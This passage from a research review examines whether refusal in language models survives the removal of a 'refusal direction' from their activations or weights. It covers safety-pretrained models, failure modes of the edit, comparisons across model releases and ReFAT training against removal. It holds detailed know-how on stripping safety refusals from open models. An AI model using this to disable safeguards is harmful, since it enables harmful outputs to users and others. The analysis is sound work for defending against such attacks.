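The four checkpoints with rewriting cover every combination of refusal dialogues and tags. Those with either addition lost fewer refusals than the one with neither, and the checkpoint with both lost the fewest. The rewriting-only checkpoint started with the most refusals and still lost many of them, so a high refusal rate before the edit did not by itself protect a model.

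Some of the benefit that Maini and colleagues reported for tags may have come from the SafeBeam decoding procedure. Agnihotri and colleagues do not mention SafeBeam and appear to have used ordinary decoding. If so, anything the tags contributed in their experiments was in the weights, which makes their result for tags more useful than the original in this respect.

Qwen3 kept all its refusals after the edit although nobody describes it as safety-pretrained, so a model can resist the edit for reasons other than safety pretraining. The edit may have missed the mechanism behind Qwen3's refusals, and the same could be true of the resistant SafeLM checkpoints.

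### The direction in the published method

Agnihotri and colleagues describe a way of calculating the refusal direction that differs from the standard difference in means. They collect activations at a chosen layer for a small set of harmful prompts and a small set of harmless ones, then subtract each class's mean from the activations in that class. They pool the results, apply principal component analysis (PCA), and take the first component, the direction along which the points vary most, as the refusal direction.

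Subtracting each class's own mean removes the difference between the class means, which is what the standard method measures. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The means are (5, 0) and (1, 0), and their difference is (4, 0), which points along the first axis. After the subtraction, the points in both classes are (0, 1) and (0, −1). All the remaining variation is along the second axis, so PCA returns (0, 1).

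Removing (0, 1) from the original activations moves both harmful points to (5, 0) and both harmless points to (1, 0), so the gap between the classes is still 4. A model that refuses when the first entry is large would refuse exactly as before, even though its refusal depends on a single direction.

Subtracting one common mean from all the points would have worked in this example. The common mean is (3, 0), the points become (±2, ±1), and the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. PCA then returns (1, 0). For two classes of equal size whose means differ by *d*, the covariance matrices, which record how much the points vary in every direction, satisfy

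Σ(total) = Σ(within classes) + ¼*dd*ᵀ

Centring within each class removes the last term, the only one that contains *d*. In the example, all of the variance of 4 along the first axis comes from that term.

The method as described could still find a refusal direction, because harmful prompts differ in how strongly they trigger refusal, and this variation survives the subtraction. For example, four harmful prompts could lie at (7, 1), (7, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and four harmless ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1), two at each point. The class means are the same as before. The centred harmful points now vary by ±2 along the first axis, so the pooled variance is 2 along that axis and 1 along the second. PCA therefore returns (1, 0), the correct refusal direction.

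The edit did remove many refusals from several systems, so either something like this happened in the real models or Agnihotri and colleagues ran a different calculation from the one they describe. One reason to suspect a different calculation is that they say they followed a public recipe, Hugging Face's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), which uses a normalized difference in means. The paper links to the code for the experiment, and only the code they ran can show which direction they removed.

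If they ran the calculation as described, the tagged checkpoints may have resisted the edit because tagging changed which component came first, without making refusal any more spread out. Training a model to predict tags might make its activations vary a lot with something other than refusal, such as how likely a tag is to appear next. In the example above, if the second entry varies by ±2 instead of ±1, the variance along that axis rises from 1 to 4. This is more than the 2 along the refusal axis, so PCA now returns (0, 1) and the edit misses refusal. Nobody has checked whether this happened, but it would produce the same pattern of results.

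### Does surviving refusal have to be distributed?

Suppose instead that the edit used the standard direction. Survival would still be hard to interpret, because the outcome depends on how much of the direction the edit removed. Agnihotri and colleagues write the edited activation as

*h̃* = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

where *v* is the unit-length direction and α is a scale. The component along *v* after the edit is (1 − α) times the original component. At α = 1 nothing remains, and at α = 0.5 half of it does. The paper doesn't give the value of α, the chosen layer or the size of the two prompt sets, so it is impossible to say how severe the edit was.

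As written, the formula also applies at one chosen layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues subtracted the direction after every update to the residual stream. For example, an ordinary model and a safety-pretrained model might both refuse when the final component along the same direction is above 4. The early layers contribute 6 units in both models, and the later layers contribute 2 in the ordinary model and 5 in the safety-pretrained one. Subtracting the whole component between the early and later layers leaves 2 units in the ordinary model, which then complies, and 5 in the safety-pretrained model, which still refuses.

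The second model's safety signal is spread over more layers but still lies along one direction. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend training that spreads safety "across layers and features", but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Only spreading safety across features would defend against repeated subtraction.

The paper could have tested the claim about features more directly. For example, it could have shown that a direction controls refusal in each checkpoint by adding it to harmless prompts and seeing the model refuse, then counted how many more directions must be removed before refusal collapses. A checkpoint with distributed refusal would need more removed, for the same damage to its other abilities. Subtracting a random direction of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. The paper reports no such controls and no benchmark of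 general ability after the edit. The edited models didn't refuse harmless prompts, which is a partial check, but their answers could still have been useless.

Behavioural evidence also counts against a very deep form of refusal in SafeLM. Li and colleagues found that attacks had high success rates when they supplied a compliant opening for the reply or added an adversarial suffix to the prompt. Neither attack directly edits the model's weights or activations. A model could have refusal spread over many features and still be vulnerable to both attacks, for instance if all those features only influenced the first few words of its answer. But although SafeLM's refusal survived one internal edit, it often failed against these attacks.

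### Fifty prompts and six checkpoints

Each refusal rate is uncertain because it is based on only 50 harmful prompts. If a model refuses 45 of them (90%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. This overlaps with the interval for a model that refuses 40 (80%), which runs from about 67% to 89%.

Comparing the same prompts before and after the edit is more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. If five prompts changed and either direction of change were equally likely, the probability that all five would change in the same direction is 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%. With six changes, it falls to about 3%. Drops as large as those that Agnihotri and colleagues describe for Llama 3.3 and SmolLM2 are therefore unlikely to be noise. The ranking of the more resistant checkpoints is less certain. If one checkpoint lost 2 of 50 refusals and another lost 8, chance alone would produce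 a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, assuming the prompts are independent.

The charts have no error bars. Agnihotri and colleagues wrote "Too expensive" as the reason in the conference checklist, which is a little odd, because they could have calculated a confidence interval for a proportion from the counts they already had. (Judging all 2,000 responses with ChatGPT-5 cost them $5.07.) Testing more prompts would have been more useful than adding error bars for the existing ones.

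Because the comparison uses one checkpoint for each recipe, even a wider interval for the prompts would leave out the variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues found differences between random seeds, so part of any gap between two SafeLM checkpoints may be unrelated to their data.

The checkpoints also may not have had the same post-training. All six names contain "ift", which probably stands for instruction fine-tuning. Five begin with "mix_ift_v4", but the name of the full-recipe checkpoint, which is the most resistant, begins with "mix_ift_v9". That checkpoint therefore seems to differ from the other five in post-training as well as pretraining data, and the change in post-training alone could have made its refusals stronger.

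Minder and colleagues give a rough idea of how much post-training can change refusal behaviour when the pretraining is the same. They applied their own post-training to the SafeLM base model. The released SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts on benchmarks that measure over-refusal, while their version refused 17.3%. Their version also had a higher attack success rate.

A better-matched comparison may have been available. The public collection of these checkpoints, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, includes a "mix_ift_v9" model whose name indicates rewriting and tags. It also lists base models without instruction tuning and, judging by the names, models with tags added to raw data. The models with tagged raw data would help separate the effect of tags from the effects of filtering and rewriting.

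None of the six SafeLM variants isolates refusal dialogues, so the experiment doesn't test Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that "refusal-only" stages are easy to neutralize. The one checkpoint with refusal dialogues and no tags also has filtering and rewriting, and it was among the checkpoints the edit affected less. The conclusion may still be true of chat models that learned to refuse only in post-training, such as Llama 3.3.

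### A larger test with the opposite result

Minder and colleagues, among them Andy Arditi, studied 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Their form of safety pretraining adds comments to existing documents. They selected text that Maini and colleagues' classifier gave a harm score of 3 or more, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and an equal amount of harmless text. For each selected document, a language model wrote a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, on what the text so far meant in light of a written set of values. A special token introduced each reflection and later marked the assistant's turn in conversations.

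The experiment compared five versions of the model. One had reflections throughout pretraining, another had them only in the final stage of pretraining, and a third had them in both. The two baselines had no reflections, and one of them also received no training signal from the harmful documents. All five then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, of which 10% concerned safety. Differences between them are therefore easier to attribute to pretraining than differences between checkpoints with different instruction tuning.

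Before any edit, the three models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than either baseline. Minder and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction from the residual stream, citing Arditi and colleagues' method. Every model lost its robustness to harmful requests, and the models with reflections lost the most. General abilities did not suffer, so broad damage to the models does not explain the loss.

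One explanation they offer is that better alignment gives a model a sharper internal representation of harm, which makes that representation easier to find and remove. That would be the opposite of the hypothesis about distributed safety. The size of the losses is weak evidence for this explanation, though, because a model that starts with more protection can lose more. Suppose one model starts with an attack success rate of 20% and another with 40%, and removal brings both to 80%. The first has lost 60 points and the second 40, but they end up equally exposed. The experiment does show that pretraining on these reflections did not preserve refusal when the direction was gone.

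The models' values held up better. Minder and colleagues tested these with questions about their written values and with two-option dilemmas about risky behaviour by an AI. Removal made the scores worse, but the models that had seen reflections from the beginning of pretraining stayed ahead of the others. Minder and colleagues interpret this as a sign that values sit deeper than refusal. But the same result would be expected if the refusal direction plays a smaller part in answering such questions. The tests compare the probabilities of fixed options, and Epifantsev and colleagues found very little of the refusal direction in one model's activations on hazardous multiple-choice questions. To show that the values are hard to remove, someone would have to look for a direction that controls them and remove it.

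Other results suggest that refusal in these models came largely from post-training. When Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning, attack success dropped sharply once any were present and fell only modestly further beyond 5%. Models that saw reflections from the start of pretraining resisted jailbreaks no better than models that saw them only at the end. Replacing the special token in the chat template with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time broke refusal without any edit to the activations. Refusal in these models therefore depended heavily on a familiar marker and was not deeply rooted, whatever direction it used.

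The two studies may differ because the reflections taught the models to evaluate text, whereas the SafeLM recipe includes dialogues in which an assistant declines. Perhaps refusal becomes harder to remove only when pretraining includes examples of it. The rewriting-only SafeLM checkpoint fits this explanation, because it had no refusal dialogues in pretraining and lost many refusals. The checkpoint with tags but no refusal dialogues does not fit, because it kept most of its refusals.

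The differences in method alone could explain the conflict. If Agnihotri and colleagues removed the wrong direction, or only part of the right one, their tagged checkpoints might fail under the edit that Minder and colleagues used. Minder and colleagues also measure success differently. They normally count an attack as successful if any of five sampled answers complies, which is much stricter on the model than judging one answer. A model with an independent 10% chance of complying in each answer would fail this test 41% of the time. Running the same edit on both families of models, with the same prompts and scoring, would remove these differences.

 

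Because the larger experiment used matched post-training, it deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether safety pretraining reliably protects refusal. It shows that at least one kind of safety pretraining does not, but leaves open whether the SafeLM recipe does better.

### The models available for further tests

Minder and colleagues have released their safety-pretrained models, along with checkpoints from during pretraining. SafeLM is therefore no longer the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, as Li and colleagues called it in June 2026. dlab-spp's *filtered 1.7b base*, a model card that evidently belongs to the same project as Minder and colleagues' models, lists ten checkpoints of a smaller filtered model, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Researchers could give each checkpoint in such a series the same post-training and see when a removable refusal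 direction first appears.

The evidence is still thin, consisting of two direction-removal experiments on models of 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, both far smaller than the most widely used models. Sam and colleagues introduced the SafeLM interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run. The resulting models would be good for testing whether early exposure makes refusal harder to remove, but they also have 1.7 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters but left mechanistic analysis to future work.

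Nobody appears to have published a replication of Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment on the SafeLM checkpoints, or a test of weight orthogonalization on any safety-pretrained model. The lack of an orthogonalization test is a serious gap for open models. Orthogonalization is equivalent to complete ablation throughout the network, so a SafeLM checkpoint that still refuses after a partial edit at one layer could lose its refusals if someone orthogonalizes its weights.

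## Why some released models resist removal

Qwen3 14B kept all its refusals in Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment, although nobody describes it as safety-pretrained. Researchers have reported other released models that go on refusing after an edit meant to stop them. It is tempting to conclude that these models spread refusal widely, but there are at least four explanations:

- Refusal uses several directions, and the edit removes too few of them.
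- The researchers estimated the direction badly, so the edit mostly removes something else.
- The architecture blunts the edit, because a later step restores part of what the edit took out.
- Later layers compensate by producing a new refusal signal when the usual one is missing.

Removal can fail even when refusal depends on a single direction, either because the direction was estimated badly or because the model's architecture makes it hard to remove, so each explanation needs its own test.

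### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the idea that one direction controls refusal. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains the models, to search for vectors that control refusal in both directions. Adding more of such a vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They studied models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found whole regions of these vectors.

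They call a region of this kind a concept cone. It starts from perpendicular vectors *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ of length 1 and contains every combination

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Negative amounts are excluded because they could work against refusal.

A cone does not explain why refusal would survive an edit, because every vector in it has to pass the removal test. Removing any one of them should therefore be enough to stop refusal, and a wider cone gives an editor more vectors to choose from.

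A cone can exist even when refusal depends on only one quantity. Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever its components along *b*₁ and *b*₂ add up to more than 5, and harmful prompts have components (4, 4). Removing *b*₁ leaves (0, 4), whose sum is 4, so the model complies. Removing *b*₂ has the same effect, and removing the diagonal between them leaves (0, 0). Adding 6 units of either vector to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) makes the model refuse. Every direction between *b*₁ and *b*₂ likewise stops refusal when removed and causes it when added, so these directions form a cone.

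Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. Subtracting one direction doesn't immediately change the component along the other, but the next layer takes the whole vector as input. Suppose a later layer adds twice the first entry to the second, turning (3, 1) into (3, 7). Setting the first entry to zero beforehand gives (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the second entry ends at 1 instead of 7.

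For this reason, Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it only if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected, including through later layers. They report several refusal directions that meet this standard and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. These directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

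Refusal can survive the removal of one direction only if the model has other directions that trigger it. Suppose prompts about weapons have components (5, 0), prompts about fraud have (0, 5), harmless prompts have (0, 0), and the model refuses if either component is above 2. With equal numbers of weapons and fraud prompts, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is (2.5, 2.5). Removing that direction turns (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5), and the model still refuses because the first component is above 2.

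The harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues separated are probably not alternatives in this sense. They were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, but one seems to represent a judgement about the request and the other the decision to decline it. If the judgement leads to the decision, blocking either one should stop refusal. The pair would make refusal harder to remove only if the judgement could also affect the output without going through the refusal direction.

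### Different reasons for refusing

Joad and colleagues looked for separate directions by sorting prompts into 11 sets according to why a model should decline them. Some sets concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others contained incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a human. One set contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

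In Gemma 2 9B, the 11 directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

The researchers then added each direction to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each group. At the strengths used for their main results, adding the direction raised both refusal rates to at least 90% in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B Chat, which left the rates at 50% and 47%.

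Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob that raises refusal and over-refusal together. The choice of direction mostly changed the refusal's style. The direction for humanizing questions made the model stress that it is not human, and the one for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion.

The directions agree at high strength partly because their effects can't differ once the model refuses everything. But the researchers also tried weaker settings and describe the same trade-off there, although the non-safety directions took slightly longer to reach full refusal.

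Their analysis of features suggests how different directions can have the same effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features, and found a small core of refusal features that all 11 sets share, along with many others that belong to one or a few sets. Suppose the first entry of a vector is a shared feature that controls refusal, and the other entries only affect style. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but adding either raises refusal by the same amount.

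Removal had less uniform effects across types of request. When the researchers removed the safety direction, refusal of safety prompts collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and humanizing requests. Those refusals therefore depend at least partly on something other than the safety direction. This is good evidence that refusal as a whole has several components, but weaker evidence that refusal of harmful requests does, which is what matters for safety.

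Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested that distinction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added and removed sets of one, two, three or five directions, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answers stayed coherent. For harmful prompts, one direction was enough and adding more helped little, even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Several single directions worked about equally well.

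They also studied models that had been told to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal in these models. This fits the earlier observation that an edited Llama 2 still declined many harmful requests when its system prompt included an instruction to be safe.

The experiment used 50 prompts per condition and two models on which removal works. It shows that refusal of harmful prompts can be simple to control, but it does not show whether controlling refusal takes more directions in a model that resists removal.

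### A badly estimated direction

Joad and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the estimate matters. They removed each of the 11 directions from models and tested them on a common pool of prompts that the models had rightly refused before the edit. They then did the same with a direction computed from a mixture of prompts from all 11 sets. The table gives the share of refusals that each edit turned into non-refusals.

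| Source of the removed direction | Qwen 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Prompts about crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech prompts | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The prompts used to estimate each direction can explain the gap between 1.8% and 81.1% in Gemma 2, whereas the number of directions removed cannot, since it is one in every row. Someone who tried only the general safety direction would have classed Gemma 2 as highly resistant.

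The low figures are a little puzzling, though, because the paper also states that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, and Arditi and colleagues found a near-total loss of refusal in Llama 3 8B. The common pool may contain many prompts that the safety direction was never meant to cover.

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference in means with directions they found by gradient descent. Directional ablation stopped refusal about equally well with either, but the optimized directions did less damage on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference in means and to 51.4 with the optimized direction. Across seven models, the average loss was 40% smaller with the optimized directions.

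Researchers reject candidate directions that disturb harmless answers too much. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, particularly in the Qwen2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large to count as successful. If only a few acceptable candidates remain and they happen to be weak, the model can appear resistant even though a better direction exists.

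A few extreme values can also distort an average. Suppose the difference that controls refusal is (3, 4, 0), but the third coordinate occasionally takes enormous values unrelated to refusal. If the harmful sample happens to contain more of these values, the difference in means might come out as (3, 4, 20), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 to the true direction.

For a new harmful prompt without the extreme value, the activation might be (3, 4, 0). Removing the estimated direction leaves about (2.82, 3.76, −1.18), which keeps 94% of the original component along the true direction. The model would probably keep refusing, even though its refusal is one-dimensional. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that other researchers attribute failed edits of Gemma 3 to coordinates with extreme values.

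The difference in means can also mix a harmfulness signal with the refusal signal. If an edit removes mostly the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal may still affect the output.

### A gain after the edited matrix

Weight orthogonalization prevents each matrix from writing along the refusal direction. The proof that this matches directional ablation assumes that nothing changes the matrix's output before it enters the residual stream. That assumption fails in Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, where a normalization step divides the output by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain.

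In the earlier example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the edit changed a matrix's output from (3, 1, 2) to (1.44, −1.08, 2). The new output has no component along the direction:

0.6 × 1.44 + 0.8 × (−1.08) = 0

Now suppose the gains are (1, 2, 1). The vector becomes (1.44, −2.16, 2), and its component along the direction is

0.6 × 1.44 + 0.8 × (−2.16) = −0.864

The edit removed the component, but the gain created a new one. Dividing by the root mean square, about 1.55 here, only shrinks the new component to −0.56.

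The size and sign of the new component depend on what else the matrix writes, so it is not a fixed fraction of the old one. For an original output of (1, 3, 2), the edit gives (−0.8, 0.6, 2), the gains change this to (−0.8, 1.2, 2), and the component is +0.48 before the division. Only an experiment can show whether the component is strong enough to cause refusal.

More generally, if *u* is the edited output and γ the list of gains, the component along *r̂* before the division is the sum of γᵢ*r̂*ᵢ*u*ᵢ over all coordinates. It is zero for every edited output only if the gains are equal wherever *r̂* is nonzero. In the example, gains of (2, 2, 1) would keep the component at zero because they multiply both relevant coordinates by the same factor.

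This problem affects edits to the weights. Directional ablation can subtract the component from the residual stream after the gain has acted, so if ablation stops refusal in a model and the weight edit does not, the gain is a likely cause. The gain can't explain the results for SafeLM, because Agnihotri and colleagues changed activations, not weights.

### Later layers that compensate

When researchers switch off one component of a language model, later components sometimes perform part of its function, an effect usually called self-repair. Joad and colleagues describe a related finding by Prakash and colleagues (2026), who identified refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed.

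In a compensating model, the later layers contribute more of the refusal direction after the edit than they did before it. Their contribution might rise from 2 units to 5, whereas the model in the earlier example kept refusing because its later layers always contributed 5. To detect compensation, researchers have to measure the later layers' contribution with and without the edit.

Completely ablating the original refusal direction at every layer prevents later components from rebuilding the signal along it, so any compensation must use another direction. Such compensation is hard to distinguish from multiple existing refusal directions, except that the backup direction would be inactive in the unedited model. Developers can train a model to rebuild refusal in this way, but it is unclear whether ordinary post-training has the same effect.

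### Five pairs of releases

The developer of one removal method claims that direction-based edits increasingly fail on new models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. In the four main pairs, the models had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the newer one came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. The fifth pair compared two smaller Qwen models.

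Young applied several kinds of edit to every model, with the same limit on how much an edit could disturb answers to harmless prompts. Three were direction-based (four for the small pair): the difference in means, a variant that aims to reduce side effects, and an edit that removes up to four directions. Another, called the fitted edit here, changes the matrices so that harmful prompts produce outputs more like those for harmless prompts, without estimating a refusal direction.

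The main measure was residual refusal, the share of 972 harmful prompts that a model still refused after the edit. The prompts came from four public benchmarks and from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, and none of them were used to find or select the edits. A separate model, WildGuard, judged the answers.

The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer model refused than the older one. A negative number means the newer model refused less often.

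| Release pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the fitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models kept from about 1 point less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points more. No newer model in the main pairs kept more refusal than its predecessor after every kind of edit, so removal did not become uniformly harder.

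Refusal rates before any edit affect how the rates after editing should be interpreted. The newer large Qwen model refused 13.1 points more than the older one before any edit and 10.7 points more afterwards, so direction-based edits removed slightly more refusal from the newer model. In Mistral Small, a gap of almost 18 points disappeared after the edits. Only the OLMo pair refused at nearly equal rates before any edit and at very different rates after direction-based edits.

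#### Variation between runs

Finding an edit involves some randomness, and Young found only one edit of each kind for each large model. For the small Qwen pair, Young repeated the whole process. All ten results changed, by a median of 9.4 points and as much as 25.2. One result, measured after the fitted edit, was a gain of 14.2 points in the first run and zero in the second.

Young used these repeats to estimate the uncertainty for the large models under two assumptions about run-to-run variation. The first is that the standard deviation is 9.2 points at every refusal rate. The second is that it shrinks near 0% and 100%, following 0.83 × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the refusal rate. This gives about 21 points at a rate of 50% and 4 points at 5%.

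The OLMo increase after direction-based edits was the only change between releases that exceeded run-to-run variation both when the standard deviation was assumed constant and when it was assumed to depend on the refusal rate. Under the first assumption, the increase had a 95% interval of 22.1 to 51.7 points. However, the estimate of run-to-run variation comes from ten repeats of much smaller models. If the true variation is at the upper end of its plausible range, the increase no longer exceeds it under the second assumption.

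#### The source of the prompts

Gemma's small average increase, 4.7 points over all 972 prompts, came entirely from the malicious-code requests, on which the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal after direction-based edits. On the 772 prompts from public benchmarks, it kept 6.8 points less. The OLMo increase appeared in both groups, at 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code requests, many of which the edited models never refused.

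The choice of judge mattered less for OLMo. The increase was 36.9 points with WildGuard and 32.3 with another judge. The second judge is a useful check because WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer, and both OLMo releases were trained on data associated with WildGuard. Neither judge has been checked against human labels on edited models.

The refusal rate can fall by more than the rate of harmful answers rises. Of the edited large models' answers that WildGuard did not count as refusals, a separate classifier judged 75.1% harmful.

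### What the release comparison adds to the four explanations

Within the Gemma and OLMo pairs, the refusal rate depended enormously on which edit Young used.

| Refusal of harmful prompts | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 4 31B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.3% | 89.3% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Difference in means | 73.8% | 90.1% | 33.5% | 68.3% |
| Variant with fewer side effects | 45.2% | 40.4% | 3.6% | 65.0% |
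| Up to four directions | 65.2% | 67.8% | 27.3% | 41.7% |
| Fitted edit | 26.6% | 0.6% | 13.3% | 10.8% |

Testing only one edit can be misleading, as Gemma 4 shows. The difference-in-means edit left refusal at its original level, but the fitted edit removed almost all of it. A poor estimate of the direction could explain why the first edit failed, though Young did not test the cause. Young also points out that both Gemma models have coordinates with unusually large gains, so extreme values alone don't explain why that edit failed only on the newer model.

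The results count against a simple rule that removing more directions removes more refusal. In seven of the ten models, the variant with fewer side effects left less refusal than the edit that removes up to four directions, although the variant removes only one. In Olmo 3.1, the four-direction edit did best among the direction-based methods, so resistance there may still involve several directions. The comparison is imperfect because the methods also differ in how they choose and weight their directions.

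Young mentions one possible reason for Olmo 3.1's resistance. In an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, training on refusals with more varied openings made the associated changes in activations less one-dimensional and made single-direction removal less effective. Nobody has measured whether this happened in Olmo 3.1.

The fitted edit's success on Olmo 3.1 is consistent with refusal having several directions in that model, since this edit can change the matrices in more complex ways. But the edit also has a different objective and does not depend on an estimated direction, so its advantage could come from any of these differences. The ranking was reversed in the newer large Qwen model, where the fitted edit left 40.4% refusal and the single-direction variant left 14.0%.

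All four models in the table apply a gain after the edited matrices. As a control, Young therefore applied the variant with fewer side effects while accounting for the gains. Refusal fell by a further 4.2 points in Gemma 2, 19.9 in Gemma 4, 3.1 in OLMo 2 and 7.5 in Olmo 3.1. The gap between the two OLMo models narrowed only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so the gain explains little of that gap for this edit. Young did not make the same correction for the other two direction-based methods.

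The larger drop in Gemma 4 is harder to attribute to the gain. The corrected edit also lowered the model's average score on five capability tests by 21.4 points, so general damage may have caused some of the drop in refusals. Young confirmed the algebra of the correction but did not measure the refusal component in the residual stream while the models ran.

Young did not measure compensation by later layers either. The newer releases differ from the older ones in depth, attention design and post-training, all of which could affect how well later layers compensate. The comparison also tested only one deterministic answer per prompt, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether reasoning would restore some refusals.

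### Interpreting residual refusal

If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, the model needed that direction to refuse. A failed removal is weaker evidence about the model's internal structure. It shows that enough of the refusal mechanism still works, but that mechanism could involve ten directions, or one that the researchers failed to find.

The refusal that remains after an edit is also only an upper limit on how much a determined editor would leave. Young's best edit left 14.0% refusal in Qwen3.8 27B and 10.8% in Olmo 3.1. Other people had already published edited versions of the same models that refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the prompts, and their edits changed ability by no more than 1 point on average. A model that still refuses often after one attempt may therefore refuse much less after another, whatever its internal structure.

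Which requests a model still refuses after the edit can be more informative than how many it refuses. If they all concern one subject, that subject may have its own refusal direction. If the most blatant requests are still refused in every subject, the edit may have weakened a single shared signal without removing it. The malicious-code requests in the Gemma pair could be an example of a subject with its own direction, but the newer Gemma already refused them 27 percentage points more often before any edit.

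Researchers would need three checks before concluding that refusal is distributed across several directions because it survives the edit. First, they would need the addition test described earlier to show that the removed direction controls refusal. Second, they would need to confirm that the edited model's residual stream contains none of that direction, which would rule out a leak through the gain. Third, they would need to compare what the later layers write with and without the edit, which would show whether a backup had switched on. If refusal survived and no backup appeared, the most likely explanation would be other directions that were active from the start.

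Nobody appears to have published all of these measurements for Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 or SafeLM. Of the three, Olmo 3.1 is the best candidate for distributed refusal, for two reasons. It still refused at least 41.7% of harmful prompts after each of three direction-based edits. The gain also explains little of the difference between Olmo 3.1 and its predecessor in the one edit that Young corrected.

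## Models trained to keep refusing after the direction is removed

Several groups have trained models to resist direction removal. These models can serve as positive controls because researchers know where the resistance came from. A good measurement of durable refusal should give a clear result on them. Researchers can also use them to check whether durable refusal has to occupy more directions than ordinary refusal, and whether a model that keeps refusing after one intervention also keeps refusing after others.

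### Removing the direction during training

Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one small model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) extended this check to four kinds of jailbreak and three larger models. Successful jailbreaks shifted the activations against the refusal direction in every model. Resetting the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests largely stopped the attacks from working. This suggested that adversarial training could be made faster by subtracting the direction instead of searching for real jailbreaks.

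Their training loop, called ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and compute the difference in means at every layer.
2. Take harmful requests paired with refusals. With probability *p*, subtract the refusal direction at every layer while the model processes the request.
3. Update the weights to make the refusal more likely, whether or not the direction is present. Train on harmless requests with helpful answers as well, without subtracting anything.
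4. Recompute the directions after every four updates, because the model's activations have changed.

For one harmful request, the average loss is

−*p* log *P*(refusal | direction removed) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(refusal | direction present)

Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 with the direction present and 0.1 with it removed. The two losses are about 0.1 and 2.3, so most of the training signal comes from the second case. The model can reduce the second loss only by basing its refusal on something other than the missing direction. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

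Yu and colleagues then tested the finished models by removing the direction again. The table gives the attack success rate before and after removal.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% → 53.3% | 4.9% → 50.8% | 7.6% → 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% → 85.6% | 13.5% → 70.0% | 5.8% → 21.1% |
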